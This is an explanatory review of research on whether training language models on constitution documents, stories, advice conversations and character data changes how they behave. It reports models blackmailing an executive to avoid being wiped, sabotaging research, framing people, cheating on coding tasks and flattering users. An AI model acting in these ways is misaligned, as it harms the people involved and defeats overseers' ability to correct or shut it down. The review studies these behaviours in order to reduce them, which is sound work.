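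The descriptions of Pangolin work differently from the documents about cakes. A model answers in German because the prompt calls for Pangolin's reply and Pangolin replies in German, not because the model has concluded that German would serve the user. Documents saying that an assistant values honesty could work in the same way, by changing which character the model writes as, perhaps without changing any belief about suppliers.

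## Training a model on accounts of its own character and on giving advice

Anthropic has published a document called a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should think, behave and weigh their goals against each other. A model fine-tuned on thousands of articles about this constitution should learn to answer questions about it, much as Llama learned to say that cakes bake at 450°F. But the model might still ignore the constitution when given a task that doesn't mention it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured what Claude models did after training on such articles, on stories, on examples of good conduct, and on conversations in which the model only gave advice.

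### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handles an organization's email and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It reads that Kyle, who has authority over the system, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the wipe. In other scenarios, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues call these scenarios honeypots because each offers the model an unethical way to reach its goal. The model acts by using tools and isn't asked about its values, so its rate of misconduct measures its behavioral track.

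Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the pretrained models they were built from. Anthropic finished pretraining both before it published the scenarios, so neither could have been pretrained on text about them.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude blackmailed people because its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, left a gap. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it based on its pretraining text, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. If they are right, training a model on text that changes its predictions about how AIs behave should change its own behavior, even if that text never mentions blackmail.

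### Documents and stories about Claude

The experimenters first had a pretrained model read the constitution and write 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that acts in line with it. None of the stories were aimed at blackmail or the other honeypots. They then trained a base model on the stories, followed by ordinary chats so that it could work as an assistant. This model misbehaved significantly less often in the honeypots than one trained only on the chats.

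They then built a much larger collection with synthetic document fine-tuning. The most useful documents either imitated ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution. Training on more than 300 million tokens of this material, including some stories, cut the rate of blackmail from over 60 percent to 25 percent. A version with more emphasis on positive stories cut it from 65 percent to 19 percent. The rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens.

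About 12,000 of the later stories showed an AI with good "mental health," which sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and they narrated what it thinks and feels. Many described only a hard conversation with a user. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

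A story about an AI that behaves well demonstrates conduct, but not the conduct that the honeypots test, so a drop of 46 percentage points is hard to explain as copying. The result looks more like that of the Pangolin experiments, though the effect is far larger and the trait is much broader than answering in German.

Kutasov and colleagues trained many models on different mixtures of documents. The models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. This is good evidence that the models had not just memorized a text. It is weaker evidence that knowing the constitution caused the better behavior, because training on more documents could improve recall and behavior separately.

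The format of the text also mattered. The experimenters turned each set of documents into chats in which a user asked about the assistant's values or beliefs and the assistant replied with the documents' content. Models trained on these chats recalled the constitution less accurately than models trained on the documents and made up more of it, but did only slightly worse on open-ended questions. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models mostly learn facts from documents and learn how to use those facts from chats. If so, a chat full of unfamiliar facts may teach the assistant to invent things when asked about itself.

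### Examples of refusing, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop a model from taking honeypots in the obvious way, by training it on examples of refusing them. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios very similar to the tests. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats can sabotage a rival system that is about to replace it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (about 30 million tokens) in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misconduct across the three kinds of honeypot fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent.

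The researchers got a much better result by changing how the assistant explained itself. They added an instruction to the prompt when generating the examples, then removed it before training. The best instruction described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception and argues openly against rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to humans. The assistant still refused to cheat, but now it tended to discuss its ethical obligations instead of just passing up the chance. Training on these transcripts cut misconduct to about 3 percent, and expanding the set to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 percent. Both sets of examples showed the same action, so the difference came from the text around it.

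Here the model was trained on conduct, so the result doesn't measure transfer from words to actions, but it does show that a demonstration can be a poor way to teach conduct. An assistant that files its repair report and leaves its rival alone might be honest, obedient, or unaware that it could do otherwise. The better transcripts include reasons that rule out some of these interpretations.

### Giving advice

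In the most informative experiment, Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faces the temptation. The user has a reasonable goal, could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks for advice. In one conversation, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defenses act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. Claude declines to name a threshold and says that the operations teams, the leadership and perhaps regulators should help decide. It asks what went wrong when an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, and suggests letting software act alone only where its actions are easy to reverse.

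Three million tokens of these advice conversations reduced misconduct in the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the honeypots. The model trained on advice also did best in an automated audit of a wider range of misbehavior, where training on the imitation honeypots had brought little improvement. Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitation honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

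The advice had to be good for the training to work well. To generate each conversation, the experimenters had Claude draft a difficult request, criticize and rewrite it, and answer it under an instruction to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then read the whole conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Misconduct was about 1 percent with the full procedure and 2 percent without the revision of the requests, but it stayed at 19 percent without the final rewriting of the answers.

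That comparison serves much the same purpose as a control model trained on gardening essays would in an experiment on honesty. Both models trained on the same kinds of request in the same format, and Claude wrote both sets of answers. If fine-tuning on any thoughtful chats made a model safer, or if requests that raise ethical questions were enough by themselves, the unrevised conversations should have worked about as well as the revised ones. They left the model close to Sonnet 4's starting 22 percent, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the content of the answers.

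The advice result is strong evidence of cross-track coupling. The model was trained on conversations about what somebody else should do, then tested on a job with tools in which the model itself was in trouble. The training conversations contained no emails to intercept and no plan to wipe the assistant. In the vending business, the equivalent would be training a model to advise shopkeepers about honest bargaining and finding that it stopped inventing quotes in its own negotiations. The result doesn't give a transfer ratio, because the quality of advice and the rate of blackmail have no common scale, but the change in conduct was about as large as the starting rate allowed.

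Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers trained the model on single-exchange chats about difficult advice, then tested it on blackmail-style dilemmas where it could use tools, on tasks that reward breaking a constraint, and in long conversations with a simulated client who pressed it to endorse delusions. The training improved its results on all three tests, by amounts ranging from mild to significant.

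The DeepMind researchers also found that such a result can be misleading. Because their chats contained no tool calls, some models became worse at using tools, so a model might avoid blackmail only because it can't operate the email system. Mixing in ordinary training chats helped to prevent this. Judging by one published transcript, lost skill probably doesn't explain the Claude result. In that transcript, the model trained on advice lists blackmail among its options and rejects it as a betrayal of basic ethics, then considers and rejects several other ways of resisting the wipe before it decides to comply.

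Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used rewards instead of example answers. They replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm. The model's score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose to 40 percent, compared with 13.6 percent for a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

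A separate experiment used the same set of conversations, drawn from many fields, to compare the reward for good traits with one for general helpfulness. The reward for good traits improved results on seven of ten tests, while the helpfulness reward produced no significant improvement on any. None of the tests involved programming, so the comparison doesn't cover the transfer to code.

These conversations also mix the two tracks. In one, a user asks about a medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and a good answer retracts the citation, which is itself honest conduct. So part of what Jagadeesh and colleagues found is that honest conduct in one setting carries over to another. That is valuable, but it is different from talk about honesty carrying over to conduct.

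### What the advice may have taught

A milder version of the same problem affects the Claude experiment. When Claude tells the architect that people should set the threshold, it is advising the architect to respect oversight, but it is also itself leaving an important decision to people. An assistant that learns to do this in chats has practiced something similar to letting humans decide whether to shut it down, which the blackmail test requires. Comparing training on this advice with training on advice about dilemmas unrelated to AI or oversight, such as whether to report a friend's plagiarism, would show how much of the effect depends on that practice.

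Training on the advice also teaches the model a way of reasoning. A good answer identifies who could be harmed, compares several options and explains why the tempting one is wrong. The transcript in which Claude rejects blackmail follows the same steps. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the assistant gives the user, since they turned off the model's separate thinking text when they made the data. The model could still carry the habit over to how it deliberates when it is carrying out a task.

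If that is what happened, the training changed the cognitive part of the pattern, and the conduct followed from it. This fits a dispositional account of valuing, because someone who values honesty thinks about honesty when planning. But it limits what the experiment shows about words. A model could learn to say warmly that it opposes blackmail without learning to work through a dilemma, and the advice experiment does not imply that this would change its conduct. An experimenter could separate the two effects by training one model on advice that gives only the verdict and another on the same verdicts with reasons.

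It is also unclear whose dispositions the training changes. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 under several names in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. The model misbehaved least when the prompt called it Claude, though still quite often, and significantly more under randomly chosen names. They take this as evidence that safety training had linked good conduct to a character called Claude, and that under another name the model fell back on its general idea of an AI.

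A person who values honesty doesn't become a blackmailer because her employer gives her a different name badge. Businesses routinely give assistants their own names, so a value that held only under the name Claude would be missing in many ordinary jobs. That makes a new name a weak excuse for blackmail, even though it might cue a model to write a different character. The published comparison used Sonnet 4 itself. Repeating it on the model trained on advice would show whether training on advice, which rarely depends on the adviser's name, improves conduct under every name.

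A similar gap appeared in what the models said. After training on the constitution, a model answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The gap remained when the later chats included high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues still found it in Claude Opus 4.5. So a model can learn what Claude values partly as a fact about somebody else, and a questionnaire that asks only about Claude would measure knowledge of the constitution more than endorsement of it.

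Google DeepMind found the same gap between what models say and what they do at an earlier stage of training. Its first models trained on documents about Gemini's traits could list those traits when asked for important values or principles, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Behavior improved only after the researchers had spent many weeks on failed attempts and had improved the documents.

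### Documents about AIs in general

Experiments outside Anthropic have had more mixed results. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs makes it behave the same way. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to control all of their training text. They used ordinary web text for one model and removed most discussion of AI from that text for another. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

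The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one good and one bad option. For example, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Tice and colleagues had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these scenarios, with around 2,800 documents about bad choices and 2,800 about good choices for each. On those 2,671 scenarios, the model trained on ordinary text picked the bad option 45 percent of the time. The model trained on text without discussion of AI picked it 31 percent of the time, the one trained with the documents about bad choices 51 percent, and the one trained with the documents about good choices 9 percent.

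The remaining questions came from a textbook, and none of the documents were based on them. On these questions, training on documents about good choices cut bad answers from 40 percent to 6 percent, while documents about bad choices had no effect. The difference remained after further training on chats and on pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about good choices picked the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of training worked nearly as well as spreading them throughout.

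These models were too small to use tools, and multiple-choice answers count as words rather than actions. So the experiment shows only that training on accounts of AI conduct changes a model's predictions about AI conduct, on questions that closely resemble the accounts.

For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and his coauthors trained a model the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model of 2025, on 230,000 of the same documents, about 340 million tokens. One copy was trained on documents about good choices, a second on documents about bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, without any safety training that might hide the effect of the documents.

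On the two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-weight models, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In chats, the order mostly disappeared. The copy trained on text about good choices and the copy trained on text about bad choices scored about the same on five of seven tests, and the latter did better on a sixth, which measures concern for human well-being in hard tradeoffs. In tests that required action, such as programming tasks that can be passed only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

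The remaining chat test used a slightly adapted version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario. In this test, the copy trained on documents about AIs making good choices did behave better than the copy trained on documents about AIs making bad ones, but both behaved substantially better than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making AI misconduct a more prominent subject for the model, whether the AIs in them choose well or badly.

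This comparison shows a weakness in the Claude experiments with documents. Kutasov and colleagues compared a model trained on constitution documents and stories with one trained on neither, so some of the fall from 65 percent to 19 percent could come from training on a lot of text about AIs and ethics, whatever its message. A better comparison would use stories of the same length and style in which the AI behaves badly. This objection applies less to the advice experiment, because training on the unrevised answers, which dealt with the same dilemmas, hardly helped.

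### Compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to train a model in empathy for animals because ordinary safety training largely ignores this value, so later training would neither reinforce nor oppose it. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on fewer than 3,000 synthetic documents. The documents linked being a helpful, honest and harmless AI with empathy for nonhuman creatures, and presented concern for welfare as something competent institutions practice. They trained a second copy on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs about animals, with compassionate answers. Both copies then answered 26 questions on subjects such as farming and urban planning, and another model graded the answers on up to 13 criteria.

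The copy trained on documents scored 76.8 percent, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4 percent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then gave both copies ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 percent. After 5,000 they were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, and the difference was no longer significant.

The detailed results look less like simple forgetting. The first copy lost almost 29 points and then regained about 4, while the second gained 11 points from training that never mentioned animals. Instruction training alone raised an untrained base model's score from about 10 percent to between 17 and 20 percent, so the test partly measures skill at answering questions. The comparison between formats is also uneven, because the first copy trained on about 27 times as many tokens about the subject.

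All of these scores come from written answers, and no animal's treatment depended on them. Some are still evidence about conduct in the relevant sense. One criterion is whether an answer mentions large-scale harm to animals when the question didn't raise their welfare, and a model that does this while helping to plan a city is acting on a concern for animals unprompted. Compassion also spread to a subject the documents never mentioned. Models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion toward people than models trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained significant after instruction training.

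### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Training text | Later training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, documents | Constitution documents and stories, over 300 million tokens | Ordinary chats | Blackmail with tools | 65% to 19% |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | Advice to users, 3 million tokens | None | Three honeypots with tools | 22% to about 1% |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs making good choices, about 5.5 billion tokens | Chats and ranked answers | Two-option questions | 34% to 9% |
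| OpenAI | Same kind of documents, 340 million tokens | Reinforcement learning on math, code and reasoning | Questions, chats and tasks | Clear on questions, mostly absent elsewhere |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | AI and compassion for animals, about 5 million tokens | Up to 5,000 unrelated examples | Graded written answers | Advantage of 36 points, then almost none |

The Claude experiment and the experiment on the o4-mini-sized model both used over 300 million tokens, so the amount of text can't explain why their results differed. The distance between training and test can't explain it alone either, because the Claude documents were far from the blackmail scenario and still changed the model's conduct there a great deal. Distance does fit the OpenAI results well, since the effect was clearest on questions like those behind the documents.

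The kind of document is a better explanation. Tice and colleagues wrote about many AIs making isolated choices. Anthropic's documents described one named character from many angles, and its stories explained why the character acted as it did. What a model learns about Claude is relevant to how it acts when it later works as Claude, whereas a report about an AI called Astra may teach it only about Astra. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found some support for this. Documents that attributed compassion to AI assistants made their model more compassionate than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI did.

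Documents can also either describe conduct in general terms or give examples of it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading voyages, then on examples that used only some of its rules. In a model with 110 billion weights, the documents raised compliance with the other rules from 19 percent to 53 percent. The gain shrank when they replaced the documents' worked examples of those rules with general descriptions. Anthropic's collection contained both descriptions of Claude and scenes of AIs behaving well, so its results don't show how much descriptions alone could achieve.

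Giving reasons, supposedly the other strength of the Claude data, hasn't helped everywhere. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third justified them by American interests. None of the three reduced harmful actions in a test based on the same Anthropic dilemmas, and two made such actions somewhat more common.

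Reasons may still matter despite this result. An appeal to national advantage gives a model little reason to care about the person it could blackmail. All three constitutions also included a rule to favor America, which is the AI's goal in Anthropic's published blackmail transcripts, so that rule may have worked against the others. The model was also much smaller than the Claude models and was trained on only 25 million tokens of documents.

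Later training probably explains much of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's model was later trained on mathematics, code and reasoning, and Llama on unrelated instructions. Contrary training can do much more damage. Baines and colleagues got 90 percent compliance with the charter when every example fit both the charter and the cheapest choice. When they replaced 2 percent of the examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter, compliance fell to 13 percent.

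Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters too. They added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues trained a model from scratch and turned it into an assistant afterward. Google DeepMind also had better results when it started from a pretrained model. But OpenAI also put its documents before assistant training, and the effect still faded, so the right order isn't enough to make the effect last.

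None of these studies changes one of these features while holding the others fixed, so they can't show which feature explains the disagreement. A useful experiment would train the o4-mini-sized model on documents about its own character, with stories and reasons, and then give it the same reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. If its conduct with tools improved, the kind of document would be the likely explanation for the disagreement, but if the effect faded again, the likely explanation would be the later training.

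Advice needs the same test, because none of these experiments trained a model on advice and then put it through a long period of unrelated reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues avoided the problem by mixing their conversations into the rest of the training, so rewards for truthfulness continued alongside rewards for working code. Mixing didn't work in a harsher setting, where Khursheed and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. They mixed in questions about their constitution, including its rule against gaming a measure of success, but the model cheated in its programs as often as it did without the questions.

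## Training how a character speaks

Developers can also train a model on how a character talks about ordinary things, such as a recipe, a tax form or a late bus. Few of these remarks mention values, so the model has to learn the character from the character's manner and reactions. Lambert (2026), who helped develop an open method for such training, says in a lecture that it targets "the features and behaviors of the language the model uses." A model could learn to speak like the character without changing how it acts.

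### The Open Character Training pipeline

Companies had disclosed few details of their character training when Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released a complete procedure with code. They applied it to three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, one devoted to human flourishing and a malicious one. The procedure has four steps:

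1. The experimenter writes about ten statements in the first person. The humorous character, for example, says that it isn't afraid to tease gently.
2. A larger model, the teacher, reads the list and answers many prompts in character. The student, which is the model in training, answers the same prompts without seeing the list.
3. The experimenter trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
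4. The student, now partly in character, produces 10,000 reflections on itself and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The experimenter fine-tunes it on these.

The third step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(chosen) ÷ p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected))])

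Here p is the probability the student now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the student close to its starting point. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer and less likely to give its own. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, the student mainly learns how the character differs from an ordinary assistant.

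The fourth step trains the model's words directly. When Maiya and colleagues asked a Llama model trained to be nonchalant for a long biography of itself, it wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. So the full pipeline combines what the model says about itself with in-character speech about everything else.

### Mostly a change of manner

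Maiya and colleagues judged models' traits from their answers to ordinary requests rather than from personality questionnaires, because models' descriptions of themselves often don't match how they come across. For each request, they told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which it had picked. Another model then judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 answers, they ranked about 150 traits with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Training on the loving character made the three models much more alike, raising the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. It also suppressed opposing traits such as arrogance.

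The researchers then tried to break the characters by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier trained to recognize the eleven characters identified the trained ones more reliably, on average, than characters created with a system prompt. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. For Llama, the classifier's score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.95 after the full procedure and 0.79 without the fourth step, which trains the model on self-description. That step may therefore help a character last, although it also gave the model 12,000 more transcripts in character.

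The behavior these tests measure is the style of the model's answers. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and casual versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. Maiya and colleagues say that character training changes "manner over content." The malicious character is a partial exception, since it lowered Llama's score on a set of science questions from 59 to 42 percent. However, its written traits call for plausible but misleading advice, and many of the teacher's answers were subtly wrong, so the training included examples of this behavior.

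The original study included no tasks with tools. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* describes a later test in which the released models used tools to complete a task that ended with sending an email. The classifier's score fell from between 0.86 and 0.94 on chat answers to between 0.29 and 0.55 on the emails. Guessing would score about 0.09, so some of the character remained. One reader suggested that a model might tone down its character in any email, whether or not it was using tools. The test measured only how the emails sounded, not whether a loving model made kinder decisions about what to send.

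Training can also give a model a character's voice without the character's opinions. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as historical characters such as Darwin, using either plain fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers or the Open Character Training pipeline. They then had the model assert something the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an ether, and challenged the claim. Llama 3.3 70B stood by the claim 14 percent of the time after plain fine-tuning and 62 percent after the full pipeline. It reasoned from such claims on related questions 35 and 70 percent of the time, respectively.

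The plainly fine-tuned model stayed in character. It gave the right name, birthplace and occupation 98 percent of the time, and often withdrew a claim while still talking like Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues changed several parts of the training at once, so their comparison doesn't show whether the preference pairs or the self-descriptions caused the difference. They also kept a prompt that described the character during the tests.

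### When a warmer manner changes the answer

However, changing how a model speaks can also change what it says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a model rewrite assistants' replies to be warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked them questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

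Training three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies changed their error rates by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point drop. Apart from one small model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't generally lost ability. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected warmth to increase errors because people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths, and models learn from text people wrote.

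Telling a sad user that the Earth is not flat is honest, so training the models to speak warmly made their conduct worse. The training may have shown them some of this conduct, because the warm style included validating language. But the models also validated users on new questions, where doing so meant agreeing with something false.

### One belief, many reactions

The warmth result followed from a general observation about people. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed theory, developed by the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, to predict where the effects of training would show up. Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioral therapy, holds that a few core beliefs about the self, such as "I am incapable", shape how a person reacts to events.

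A man who believes he is incapable may miss a bus and immediately think, "I can't even manage this," which Beck would call an automatic thought. He may also live by a rule such as "If I try something hard, I'll fail," avoid difficult tasks, remember his mistakes better than his successes, and put the successes down to luck. He resembles Ryle's skater, whose belief about the ice shows in many kinds of response. But Beck's theory adds that the responses have a common source, whereas on Schwitzgebel's account having the pattern of responses is enough to have the belief.

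The theory suggests an experiment in which a model learns only the automatic thoughts that go with one belief. If it learns just their wording, its other responses should not shift in any consistent direction. If it learns a gloomy tone, it should favor all negative beliefs about equally. If it learns something like the belief, its rules, memories and explanations should shift toward that belief in particular.

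Wu and colleagues used three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, and incapable and capable. They adapted 173 everyday situations from clinical cases and combined them with questions such as "What went through your mind?" For each of 343 combinations, GPT-4o wrote a short reaction expressing each belief and a neutral one. Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions for any belief. The team then trained a separate low-rank adapter for each belief on each of ten open models, which had 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights.

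To measure the result, clinicians wrote an inventory of 96 situations, each with a question and six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine clinically trained raters who didn't know the answers matched 79.5 percent of the replies to the intended belief. The experimenters scored each reply by averaging the log-probabilities the model gave to the reply's tokens, which avoided penalizing replies for being long. They counted the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice, so the model never wrote a reply of its own.

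The main result covers five kinds of question that didn't overlap with the training: statements about the self, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. Averaged over the six beliefs, models chose the trained belief in 16.7 percent of cases before training and 31 to 41 percent afterward, depending on the model. In most models, this increase was similar to or somewhat smaller than the increase on questions about automatic thoughts.

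Tone explains only part of this. The trained belief accounted for 46 to 52 percent of choices with the right tone, positive or negative, compared with the 33 percent expected from equal preference. The exception was training on "unlovable," which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable." The clinicians also confused these two beliefs more than any other negative pair.

### Controls, framings and roles

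Wu and colleagues also trained adapters on the neutral reactions as a control. In three models, each with three training runs, every belief adapter chose the belief it was trained on more often than the matching neutral adapter did. The control was still necessary, because neutral training, which only taught the models to talk like an ordinary person, raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points. It also made two of the three models less likely to suggest that users in distress seek help, by 33 and 23 points.

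The size of the shift also depended on how the sentences were presented. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 22 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought diary, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same in two other models. The diary used the first person but had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so the word "I" can't explain why the model's own replies had the largest effect. Training on Sam's thoughts also changed the model's answers about itself, and training on its own replies changed its answers about Sam and about a stranger.

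During training, the prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counselor. Wu and colleagues repeated the inventory without that prompt and with one that called the model a helpful assistant. The shift was still 44 to 88 percent of its original size, and the trained belief remained more popular than others of the same tone in all ten models.

A further check weakens the inventory result. Training might only have made the model more likely to produce certain sentences in any situation, so the experimenters subtracted the score each reply received after the prompt "Say something." In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer larger for the trained belief than for others of the same tone. Much of the change was therefore a general increase in how likely the model was to say such things, whereas a disposition in Ryle's sense depends on circumstances.

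The inventory also measures only words, even in its questions about how the speaker copes. A comparable increase on the trained and untrained questions shows that speech generalizes to other speech, but it doesn't measure how much of a change in words carries over to actions.

### What the trained beliefs did to behavior

Wu and colleagues tested actions in separate tasks. Before running each task, they predicted which pair of beliefs would most affect the result. They used five sets of adapters, three from training runs of Llama 3.1 8B and one each from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each figure below is the result for the negative belief minus the result for the positive one.

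| Task | Pair expected to matter most | Difference across the five sets | How specific it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "I don't know" | Incapable, capable | +6.8 to +15.8 points | Largest for this pair in every set |
| Stating a need of one's own | Worthless, worthy | −6.9 to −15.3 points | Largest for this pair in every set |
| Stopping after hearing that an answer was wrong | Incapable, capable | +9.2 to +13.9 points | Worthless and worthy differed almost as much, except in Qwen |
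| Expecting bad treatment from others | Unlovable, lovable | +11.6 to +14.7 points | Little more than for the other pairs |
| Giving up on hard problems | Incapable, capable | +9.4 to +20.9 points | Worthless and worthy differed more in four sets |
| Conforming to a user's wrong answer | Unlovable, lovable | No consistent change | None |
| Accepting an unfavorable division | Worthless, worthy | −0.2 to −18.5 points | Opposite to the prediction |

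The first task used 817 multiple-choice questions that test common misconceptions, with "I don't know" added as an option. Without that option, the incapable and capable versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. On the questions that both got right, the incapable version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable version did. In the first Llama set, the incapable version gave it 9.8 percent and the capable version 3.1 percent. The model hadn't simply copied the phrase from its training data, because "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 incapable reactions. It appeared in 5 of the worthless reactions, and training on those had less effect on this task.

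This is good evidence that training one kind of speech can change conduct. The training included no factual quizzes, and a model that withholds an answer is doing the task badly, not just calling itself incapable. The result for needs is weaker evidence. In 30 described situations, the model favored one of several ready-made replies, such as asking for rest or giving way, and choosing a reply this way is close to what the inventory measures.

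Other results depended more on whether the trained belief was positive or negative than on the particular belief. Every negative belief lowered the models' stated confidence, trust and accuracy on social reasoning. The failed prediction was that a model that believes itself worthless would accept bad deals more readily, but the models with positive beliefs accepted more of them. The gap was largest, at 18 to 26 points, between models trained to believe they were capable and those trained to believe they were incapable. Positive training may have made models more willing to agree to things in general, but no experiment tested this.

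Wu and colleagues also produced these effects without training in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, by describing the belief in the prompt. The behavior therefore seems to follow from the belief however the model acquires it. These comparisons don't give a transfer ratio, because each compares a model holding a negative belief with one holding the opposite belief, while the inventory compares each trained model with the original. A difference of 10 points could mean that the model that believes it is incapable became more hesitant, that the one that believes it is capable became less hesitant, or both.

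### From replies to decisions

None of these tasks involved tools, and none lasted longer than a few exchanges. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, came closer to testing decisions. They wanted a model that prefers a modest safe payment to a gamble on a fortune, because a misaligned AI with that preference might accept payment for cooperating instead of trying to seize power. Their written character says, "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control," and specifies how much:

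u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

Here u(x) is how much the character values having x dollars. A coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to it, so it should take a sure $39 over the flip but turn down a sure $37.

The student wrote its own answers to open-ended situations, such as a planning problem or a request for financial advice. It learned to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of the same model that had the character description in its prompt. The main test used menus of gambles with stated odds, which were left out of the training. Two Gemma models nearly matched their teachers on this test, while two Qwen models improved much less. On four altered formats, including one that required a tool call, the best Qwen students chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on worked answers to the menus. But those Qwen students were the best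 of twelve per model, and for Gemma the models trained on the menus did as well or better.

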